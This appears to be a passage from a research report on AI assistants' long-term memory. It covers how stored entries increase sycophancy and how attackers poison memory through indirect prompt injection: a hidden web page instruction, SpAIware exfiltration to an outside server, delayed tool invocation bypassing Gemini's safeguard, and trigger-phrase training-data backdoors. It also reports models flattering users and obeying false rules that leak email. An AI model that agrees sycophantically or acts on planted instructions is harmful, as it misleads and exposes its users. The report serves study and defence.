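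Memory also helps when the user is right. When GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly without context and the user held the correct view, Mem0's entries led it to the right answer in 87% of moral cases and 38% of scientific ones. The moral figure is uncertain because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong without context. Still, the result is consistent with the other findings. An entry increases the influence of the user's belief whether it is right or wrong, so the benefit depends on how often the user is right when the model is wrong.

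Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also checked whether each change harmed ordinary recall, using a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct answers on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
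| Summary of both sides instead of entries | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as a memory system's entries, so their advantage didn't come from supplying more text. With summaries, the model still showed twice as much sycophancy on the moral questions as it did with the full conversation. The researchers also had no method for updating a summary as new conversations arrived, and the experiments on drift showed that repeated rewriting can damage stored text.

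To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's. Mem0 then sometimes recorded that the user held two conflicting views. This reduced sycophancy but left a false record of the user's views. Mem0's own redesign, which also stores the assistant's statements, should preserve more corrections if it records who made them.

Warning a model to be careful with memories can hurt its answers to questions that need them, according to *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the full dialogue in context, this raised its score by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. But its scores on questions that called for personal information fell by 13 to 21 points with every memory method tested. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average scores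 by 10 to 28 points and did not lead it to reconsider whether the memory belonged in the answer.

Better search would not be enough. Xiang and colleagues found that in three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the right memory. Stricter search can keep harmful entries out, but it also removes useful ones. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an entry into the context only if it was close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

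### Why the results differ so much

PersistBench includes 200 sycophancy cases, each combining a neutral question with stored entries, some of which express a belief or describe the user's identity or expertise. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the cases.

Two features of the design push these numbers up. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of entries and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a case if any one of three answers was sycophantic. Suppose GPT-5.2 had the same chance of failing on every answer. A 26% chance would be enough to fail 59% of the cases:

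1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 0.59

Its real failure rate per answer is probably higher, because some cases are harder than others and a model that fails a hard case once is likely to fail it again. Removing memory substantially reduced failures, so memory was still responsible for much of the problem.

| Study | What counts as sycophantic | What the memory contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Advice with no hint that the user was wrong | General profile from two weeks of use | From no significant change to +45 points |
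| Bensal and colleagues, moral questions | Switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one | The user's belief about that very question | +12 to +36 points for GPT-5.2, compared with the full conversation |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting | One-paragraph profile | +0.3 to +21.4 points, average +7 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | At least one answer in three that defers to the memory | 4 to 16 entries, selected to cause failures | 59% to 100% of cases |

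The content of the memory probably explains much of the variation. An entry in MIST contains the user's opinion on the exact subject of the question, whereas a profile of a student's interests has little bearing on whether she was right to criticise a friend's cooking. The baseline also matters, because MIST's large increases are relative to a conversation that includes a correction. In MemSyco-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 74% to 62% when it was given the full dialogue, about as much as it fell with the memory systems (to between 56% and 63%). That test is built around users mentioning a preference or something they learned at school, so the dialogue may have contained few corrections for memory extraction to omit.

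Models also differ, but it is hard to call any of them safe. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in PersistBench, yet Mem0's entries raised its sycophancy on MIST's moral questions by more than 35 points.

The studies differ on what counts as flattery and what counts as reasonable personalisation. In one of MIST's moral questions, a bully demands everyone's lunch money. MIST counts standing up to him as right and running out of the room as wrong. If a user has said that she thinks it safer to avoid confrontation, advising her to leave is not obviously sycophantic. The question is also worded as what "the user" should do, and Mem0's entries call the person who holds the belief "the user" too, so the model may take it as a question about her own values. However, crowdworkers had largely agreed on the norms behind these questions, and the full conversation expressed the same belief but produced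 only 5.7% sycophancy. Ambiguity therefore can't explain the whole difference, though 41% may overstate the harm.

None of these experiments used the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. Jain and colleagues explain that companies don't offer those features through the interface researchers use to run tests. How often built-in memory causes sycophancy in everyday use is unknown.

### Personal details where they don't belong

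Memory can make an assistant too personal in several ways, including excessive agreement. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests for irrelevant personal references and repetition, using 1,700 questions about 20 users, based on the long conversations in LoCoMo. Hu, Long and colleagues scored each model with and without memory, and found that memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%.

On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving those interests out when it had no memory, and 48.2 with the memory system Mem0. An assistant with this fault might use the user's love of hiking to explain how a refrigerator works. GPT-4o mini's answers to different questions also became more alike, because they kept returning to the same few facts about the user.

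The sycophancy questions covered false facts, moral disputes and invented memories, in which the user refers to something she never told the assistant. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting invented memories fell from 68.5 without memory to 22.2 with Mem0. Having real memories seems to make a model more likely to accept false ones, although several other models did badly even without memory.

Hu and colleagues found that memory systems often returned entries even when none was relevant. The models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. (Attention is the internal weighting of how strongly each token influences the next.) This is consistent with memory reducing the question's influence on the answer, but it doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the bad answers. Filtering or shortening the memories only partly helped,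 and often made useful personalisation worse.

### Does agreement reinforce itself over months?

These results suggest a feedback loop. A user states a belief, the system stores it, and the assistant agrees with her more readily. She grows more confident and states the belief more strongly, and the system stores that version. After some months, the assistant might endorse something it would have disputed at the start.

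Researchers have measured the first half of this loop, finding that memory systems store misconceptions and that models agree more when they read them. MIST also shows that agreement in one conversation can carry over into the next. Zep's entries produced more sycophancy when the assistant had agreed with the user in the earlier conversation than when it had contradicted her.

The MIST figures allow a rough estimate of how far this could go without any change in the user. Let sₙ be the chance that the assistant endorses her misconception in conversation n. Let c be the rate of sycophancy after an assistant that contradicted her, and v the rate after one that agreed. If only the previous conversation matters, then

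sₙ₊₁ = c + (v − c) · sₙ

and the rate settles at c / (1 − (v − c)). For Zep on the moral questions, c is 0.157 and v is 0.248, which gives 17.3%. That is barely above the 15.7% that followed a contradiction. For MemOS the rate settles at 35.5%, compared with 31.0%, and for Mem0 at 42.8%, compared with 42.1%. On these numbers, memory makes the assistant more sycophantic almost at once, and the loop then adds little.

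The estimate leaves out two things that could make the loop stronger. First, a store might come to hold twenty versions of the same belief instead of one. Second, agreement might make the user less open to contradiction. SycoDrift suggests that she would then get even more agreement, since its models failed more than twice as often with people who seemed closed to contradiction. An assistant that stops disagreeing also gives her fewer occasions to retract a mistake, and retractions worked best in MIST.

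The evidence on how sycophancy affects users comes from studies of sycophancy itself, not of memory. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems, on topics chosen so that uncritical support could do harm. The outcomes included intellectual humility and whether people preferred to take advice from an AI or from other people. Such a trial can show how flattery affects people over several weeks, but not whether memory increases the flattery, because the researchers decided in advance how each AI would behave.

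No published study appears to have followed real users and their stored memories for months to see whether agreement grows. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror users more strongly over a longer period, but their data cover two weeks, and they tested the profiles only once, at the end. The simulated customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds went through 100 rounds, but no real person took part, so the simulation could not show whether a user would become more convinced.

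Lawyers have made the argument in court. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams had sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025. According to police, her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about his mother and encouraged him to trust only ChatGPT. In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement about litigation over the same deaths, the law firm Hagens Berman alleges that GPT-4o used its memory to accumulate and build on Soelberg's ideas, and that this combined with its sycophancy to deepen his psychosis.

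These are allegations, and proving the part about memory would require evidence of what ChatGPT had stored and how that affected its later replies. A very long conversation might have a similar effect without any stored memory. Jain and colleagues cite press reports about a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

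## How do false memories get in, and how long do they last?

Attackers usually plant false memories through something the assistant reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, so they need no access to the user's account or to the model. Unlike drift and sycophancy, which can develop without anyone intending them, memory poisoning changes the assistant's behaviour for the benefit of someone other than the user. In tests, false memories have still influenced an assistant's work more than 30 sessions later.

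### The three stages of an attack

For an attack to work, the system has to write the false entry and retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model has to act on it. The chance of all three is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's web page, and hidden text on the page leads the assistant to store a false memory that she prefers this supplier. A month later, she asks for a comparison of suppliers, the system retrieves the entry, and the model puts that company first. The web page is no longer in the context, so a check of the current conversation would find only a reasonable request and a plausible preference.

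Security researchers call the use of hidden instructions in outside content indirect prompt injection. Without memory, its influence on the model ends with the conversation. A stored entry gets a new chance in every later one. If it has a 5% chance of affecting any single conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it affects at least one of the next 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

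*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways outside text can reach the memory store into four groups. The text may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. It may resemble the kind of information the agent has standing instructions to keep. It may remain in the summary when the agent condenses a long session, especially if several documents repeat it. Or it may become part of a procedure that the agent saves after finishing a task.

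Dash and colleagues tried 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes stored the false entry in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once stored, the entry changed what the agent did in a later session in 65% of cases for Hermes and 17% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, which also makes its memory more useful to an honest user. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

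### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage separately. Each of their 700 test cases paired a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory that the attacker wanted stored. In 500 cases the memory concerned conversation, such as a made-up preference or belief, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to send files. For the later stages, they tested 400 of these memories in new conversations without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory.

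| Model | Written, conversation | Written, actions | Used once retrieved, conversation | Used once retrieved, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

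The "written" columns are for models that manage their own memory, and the "used" columns are for related requests. The 60–89% range in the study's abstract corresponds to the last column, the share of related tasks in which an agent acted on a false memory after retrieving it. The introduction mistakenly presents this range as the retrieval rate, which was 94–98% for those tasks according to the results.

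When the user returned to a related subject, the attacks succeeded through all three stages in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for conversation and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, success was at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions. The system retrieved the entry for at most 18% of these requests, and the model then acted on it in at most 17% of cases. Multiplying the average success rates of the three stages can overstate the end-to-end rate. For GPT-5.4's actions, the product is 79%, which is higher than any end-to-end rate in the study, so the memories that are easiest to plant may not be the ones a model is most likely to act on.

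Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at not storing false memories, and often refused explicitly. But once a false memory was stored, Sonnet still acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Part of the difference between models comes from the software around them. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup imitating Claude's or Gemini's. When a separate program wrote the memories instead of the model, the storage rate for false memories from conversation fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Sonnet.

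Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks each on ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, and Kimi stored it 22 times. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the results show that these attacks also work on real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. OpenAI has redesigned ChatGPT's memory since the study appeared in May 2026.

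A model that stores an instruction and does nothing with it isn't necessarily safe, because a different task may lead it to act on the instruction. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, gave agents a document with a false company rule that all outgoing email must also go to an outside address. When the user later asked for a draft, three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5) leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they hardly sent any email at all. When the user supplied the text and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. The email was simulated, so these aren't rates for real products.

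### Entries that persist and entries that spread

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed false entries for longer. It joined tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging into 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions. In 93 sequences, all the tasks came from one field. The other 62 mixed fields, and 31 of those began with about 48 ordinary conversations already in memory. The attacker could normally add text to something the agent read only once, in the first task session.

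The study distinguishes persistence from propagation. An entry persists if the original stays in the store and the system retrieves it again. It propagates if its content turns up in new entries, or in harmless older ones that the system has rewritten. For example, an agent that obeys a false rule about copying invoices to an outside address might then record this as its normal way of handling invoices.

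The table gives results for the single-field trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna. Every column is for a simple attack except the last, which is for an attack that the researchers had refined against each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Written | Later tasks that retrieved it | Of these, tasks that retrieved new copies | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
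| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 40% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 98% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Layers of memory with a permanent core | 99% | 65% | 23% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 22% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98% | 86% | 38% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored some version of the false entry. The fifth, Mem0, stored it less often, possibly because its extraction step sometimes drops the instruction when it reduces a session to facts. The systems differed more at retrieval. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the false instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, and these omitted the instruction.

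The systems often copied poisoned memories into new entries, though they usually retrieved the copies together with the original. With the refined attacks, the share of poisoned retrievals that included new copies rose from 28% to 50%, averaged over the five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that a false rule looks like established practice when several entries agree on it.

In the mixed trajectories, the false entries affected fewer tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten in four systems. Letta was the exception, with about 15% of tasks affected throughout, probably because its core memory is always in the context. But when Letta's memory already held a long history, the attack affected no later tasks. Retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, perhaps because the instruction no longer reached core memory. The other systems also did better with a long history, with 5.3% of tasks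 affected for Memora, 4.7% for A-MEM, 2.6% for Mem0 and 1.5% for Graphiti.

Even at a rate of 5.3% per task, 45% of Memora's trajectories contained at least one affected task, because a trajectory had about 21 later tasks on average. If tasks were affected independently, the figure would be about 68%, so the harm seems to be concentrated in some trajectories.

These experiments measure time in sessions. A text entry doesn't decay over time, so unless the system gives it an expiry date or rewrites it, a false entry about mortgages could remain stored for years before the user asks about one.

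### Attacks on real assistants

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers, who checked links in email traffic, had found 50 different attempts in 60 days. The attempts came from 31 ordinary businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Typically, a website offered a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website add such a button.

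Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many changed an assistant's memory. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

Security researchers have demonstrated more serious attacks. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post by Johann Rehberger, showed that a Google document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT save false memories, and that an attack could also delete all the real ones. Web pages were harder to use because OpenAI seemed to have added some protection, but he sometimes got past it. OpenAI closed his report in May 2024, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

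The following month, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of what a false memory could do. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page planted an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server, and keep doing so in all later chats. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024, but it only stopped the data from leaving by that route, and web pages and documents could still write memories.

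Rehberger next tested Google's Gemini, which generally avoided saving memories while processing outside content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how a document could get around this by delaying the save until the user's next reply, which Gemini treated as permission. In his test, Gemini saved a false memory that he was 102 years old. He reported the problem in December 2024, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory, so an attentive user could have caught it.

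Companies that sell security products later published similar reports. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* warned in 2025 that attackers could plant memories through the comment sections of news sites and blogs, and listed the problem as unpatched. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file that wrote lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory. The instructions made ChatGPT leak data before answering each question.

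### Poisoned memory and poisoned weights

An attacker can also poison a model's weights by planting documents in its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that it would take a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a particular trigger phrase.

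At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. However, the largest model trained from scratch was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple effect to teach, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents in the training data could teach a current commercial model something more dangerous.

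Poisoned weights affect everyone who uses the model, while a false memory normally affects one account, or one team if the memory store is shared. But one web page can plant the same false memory for every visitor whose assistant reads the page, as the summary buttons were meant to do. A false memory can also take effect the day it is planted, whereas planted training documents have no effect until a developer collects them, trains a model on them and releases it.

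Poisoning is harder to detect in weights than in memory. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase, so ordinary tests can miss the problem. Tests of behaviour can also miss a false memory, as the three models in Leong's drafting task showed, but someone can read the memory itself. Reading works well for an entry that tells the assistant to send data to a strange address, and less well for "prefers Brand X", which looks like any other preference.

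To repair poisoned weights, a developer can return to a copy from before the poisoning or keep training on clean data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training weakened the trigger only slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. Deleting a memory entry takes seconds, but the user has to find every copy. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested a more systematic repair that withdrew every document that had carried a false entry. This removed all the stored false entries when there were records of where entries came from, but left 67% to 93% of them, depending on the model, when there were not. Motwani did not check how many genuine entries the repair also removed.

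### Filters and what they miss

One defence is to screen text before the system stores it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attempts that contained recognisable instructions but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining another filter on memory attacks made it catch both kinds at nearly the same rate, but it still caught fewer than half of all attempts.

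A filter that catches hidden instructions can still miss false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to the memory system Aegis, three for each of 120 questions. They made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filter catches 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test, but it rejected none of the 360 statements. To detect that a user has 20 playlists and not 15, a filter would already need access to the correct number.

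Telling the model not to save memories from outside content can work well, but its success depends on the model and the attacker. Pulipaka and colleagues used a carefully tuned instruction to reduce the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false conversational memories from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised it to 64.6%. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against both attacks. With simpler instructions of this kind, the models still saved memories when users asked them to.

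The system can also filter at retrieval, by ranking entries from untrusted sources lower. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis gives each entry the score

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust

where similarity measures how well the entry matches the question, and wₛ and wₜ set how much similarity and trust count. Aegis gives the user's own conversations a trust value of 0.7 and outside content a value of 0. A genuine entry therefore stays ahead of a false one as long as the false one's advantage in similarity is less than

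0.7 · wₜ / wₛ

With the default settings (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), this limit is 0.175. The false statements borrowed the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi, whose company develops Aegis, then raised the limit to 0.544 by changing wₜ to 0.35 and wₛ to 0.45. Accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But in another test, with no attack and with the correct information coming from an outside source, the same settings cut accuracy from 86% to 4% because the ranking pushed every useful entry out of the results. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the context untrusted entries can fill, which would keep some of them available, but has not tested this.

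Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. None detectably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. The retrieval filter, a language model that judged entries one by one, withheld at least one entry for 15% of questions. Of 50 rejected entries sampled, only two gave any reason for suspicion. The study treated everything in the conversations as the user's own words, so it couldn't measure the downsides of distrusting outside sources.

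The most drastic option is to stop the agent from reading its stored entries. Of the six defences Leong compared on nine open models, only this one worked, and it stopped the attack in eight. But it also removes most of the benefit of having a memory. In further tests, three models still leaked data in 33% to 98% of runs because they found the false rule again in the original document.

### Source labels and asking the user

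If the system records where each entry came from, it can keep outside information and still restrict what the agent does with it. Rehberger recommends asking the user before saving a memory. Motwani tested a later check, in which the software prompts the user only when the agent is about to act on an entry from an outside source, so the user isn't asked about entries the agent never acts on.

The test simulated 60 sessions of office work, such as paying invoices, with 150 false entries per model. In one condition, the model could see whether each entry came from the user or from outside. In another, the software also blocked actions based on outside entries until the user confirmed them, and never merged outside entries with the user's own.

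| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking: no defence | Labels only | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
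| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns come from runs without an attacker. Labels alone were enough for four of the models. Llama 4 Maverick used the untrusted entries despite the labels, so it needed the enforcement.

Enforcement required the user's input equally often with every model, because how often depended on the tasks. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer and 15 true facts from outside sources, such as a supplier's new bank account. The user had to confirm or supply each fact the first time an action depended on it, which happened in 14% of requests. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own statement. With labels alone, the cautious models asked more often, because the system merged the user's answers with outside entries and labelled the result untrusted.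 These models then asked about things the user had already told them.

Confirmation only helps if people read what they confirm. The simulated user approved one false entry in ten, which accounts for Llama's remaining 5%. When the simulated user approved half of the false entries, the figure rose to 15%. Real people might do worse, since they could check a false account number against the same email it came from. The attacks were also simple and didn't adapt to the defence.

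Labels have to survive rewriting too, or a false entry could lose its label when the agent summarises it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) signs each entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. If an entry descends from outside content, the agent can still read it but can't use it to justify a sensitive action. This stopped all the attacks in the paper's own tests and added less than a millisecond per operation. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that taking the source into account cut the success rate of planted instructions from about 80% to zero, but some attacks worked again when the attacker could forge the source.

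The buttons that Microsoft found might work without a forgery, because they put the company's request in the user's message box. A system that trusts whatever the user types would probably label the resulting memory as coming from the user.

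## What can be inspected, tested and undone when only the memory changes?

A fixed base model makes an assistant easier to audit, because investigators can read what the system has stored and change one entry at a time. Current products allow only part of this. ChatGPT's users can't see everything it may draw on, and deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude can leave behind memories made from it. Even with a complete list of entries, nobody can reliably predict what the model will do with them.

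### Testing one memory at a time

Suppose a bakery owner asks her assistant whether to borrow money for a second shop, and it recommends the loan. One of her 40 memory entries reads "Confident that a second shop will succeed". To find out whether this entry influenced the advice, a tester can ask the same question with and without it, keeping the weights, the instructions and the other entries the same. In the earlier notation, the tester compares

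f(q, R(M, q); θ) with f(q, R(M − m, q); θ)

where m is the entry and M − m is the store without it.

Models generate text partly at random, so a single answer of each kind is weak evidence. This table uses invented numbers for 50 answers in each condition.

| What the model can draw on | Answers recommending the loan (invented) |
|---|---|
| All 40 entries | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| All entries except the one about her confidence | 21 of 50 (42%) |
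| No memory | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The entry raises the rate by an estimated 34 percentage points, which is nearly all of memory's effect on this question. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.18

so the true effect probably lies between 16 and 52 points. With only 10 answers in each condition, the margin would be about 40 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that the entry had no effect.

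This test can miss the cause if two entries have the same influence. Suppose the store also contains "Has chosen premises for the second shop", and either entry alone is enough to change the answer. Removing one then changes almost nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing every possible pair of the 40 entries would take 780 comparisons, or 39,000 answers. Adding entries one at a time to an empty store would take only 2,000 answers and would reveal the influence of both, but it would miss entries that matter only in combination. If the system always retrieves the five closest entries, removing one of them also brings in the sixth, so the test measures the effect of replacing one entry with another.

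If the system had instead learned about the bakery through training, there would be no entry to remove. The developer would have to train a second model on everything except that one sentence. If the training had produced a personal adapter, the developer could detach it to get the "no memory" row of the table, but not the row above it.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Ding and colleagues cite work in which a reworded prompt recovered a concept that the model had supposedly unlearned. They also cite a theoretical result that the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of the earlier training stages, so a developer would need the full training history to match a model that had never seen the data.

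Users can try a rough version of the with-and-without test in ChatGPT by asking the same question in several temporary chats with personalisation and several without. Temporary chats never create or update memories, and users choose beforehand whether a chat may use existing ones. But according to OpenAI, turning personalisation off also leaves out custom instructions and plugins, so a difference in the answers could come from those.

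In Claude, she can turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. This also stops Claude from searching her past chats. The ordinary chats she compares with this one can save new memories, so one test might affect the next. Neither company describes a way to hide just one entry during a chat, so she would have to delete the entry, ask again and then restore it.

All these comparisons assume that the model and its standing instructions stay the same between tests. A user can't check this, and a company may change either at short notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

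### What the two products show and delete

Being able to read the store matters because the system writes most of it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may also list sources below a reply, such as a past chat or an email, but the list may not include everything that shaped the response. If the bakery owner sees only her business plan there, something else may still have influenced the advice. If she shares the conversation through a link, the list isn't included, so her accountant couldn't use it to check the answer.

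Claude's display is more complete. Anthropic promises users a list of topics that shows exactly what Claude remembers, and users can open, edit or delete each topic. But Claude can also search past chats, so it may still find a statement in the original conversation after the user removes it from a topic. When it finds something this way, it links to the original chat.

In either product, deletion is less thorough than users might expect. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the memory and the original chat, then remove the fact from the summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old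 chats she has kept.

Claude also keeps its newer memory topics after the user deletes the conversation they came from, so the user has to delete the chat and the memory separately. Its older daily summary drops deleted conversations within 24 hours.

| Control | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory | High-level summary, which may omit details; list of saved memories in some versions | List of all topics |
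| Tracing an answer | Sources below some replies, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats found by search |
| Correcting a memory | Edit the summary or a saved memory where available, or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic, or tell Claude |
| Deleting a chat | May leave a saved memory | Leaves entries made from the chat |
| Asking without memory | Unpersonalised temporary chat | Turn memory off before the first message |
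| Seeing earlier versions | Version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms | None described |
| Removing everything | "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the summary shows; past chats remain | "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those of projects |

On Anthropic's Enterprise plan for Claude, the logs record when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits her own memories. Owners can't open or edit those memories, although exports of the organisation's data include them.

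Suppose an employee's assistant, Claude, puts the wrong discount in a contract in September, and the company investigates in November. If the company exported the assistant's memory in August and October, it could compare the two exports and see that an entry had changed. It couldn't tell who changed the entry, on which day, or whether the wrong figure was there when Claude drafted the contract. If an owner turns memory off during the investigation, the entries still exist, but members can no longer view or delete them.

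Because the weights are fixed, the investigators could reproduce the mistake exactly, but only if someone had recorded the exact text that entered the context in September, the model version and its instructions. A store that software keeps rewriting may no longer contain that text.

### Why readable memory is not predictable

In the tool-drift experiments, the entry "likes to skim novels" made an agent choose a superficial check of a product catalogue, which a person reading the entry might not predict. In MIST, a single stored belief was enough to change many moral answers. An entry's effect depends on the question, the other entries in the context and how the model interprets them.

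An entry can also have less effect than its wording suggests. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction but still violated it most of the time. A user who checks the agent's memory and finds "Never send invoices without asking" can't be sure that the agent will ask.

The number of combinations also makes complete testing impossible. If a store holds 200 entries and the system retrieves five for each question, it can select them in about 2.5 billion ways, not counting their order or the different questions a user might ask. Testing the base model without memory covers none of these selections. It still shows what the model can do and how it behaves by default, but Shao and colleagues found that a model that refuses harmful requests in such a test may comply when its context includes summaries of past work.

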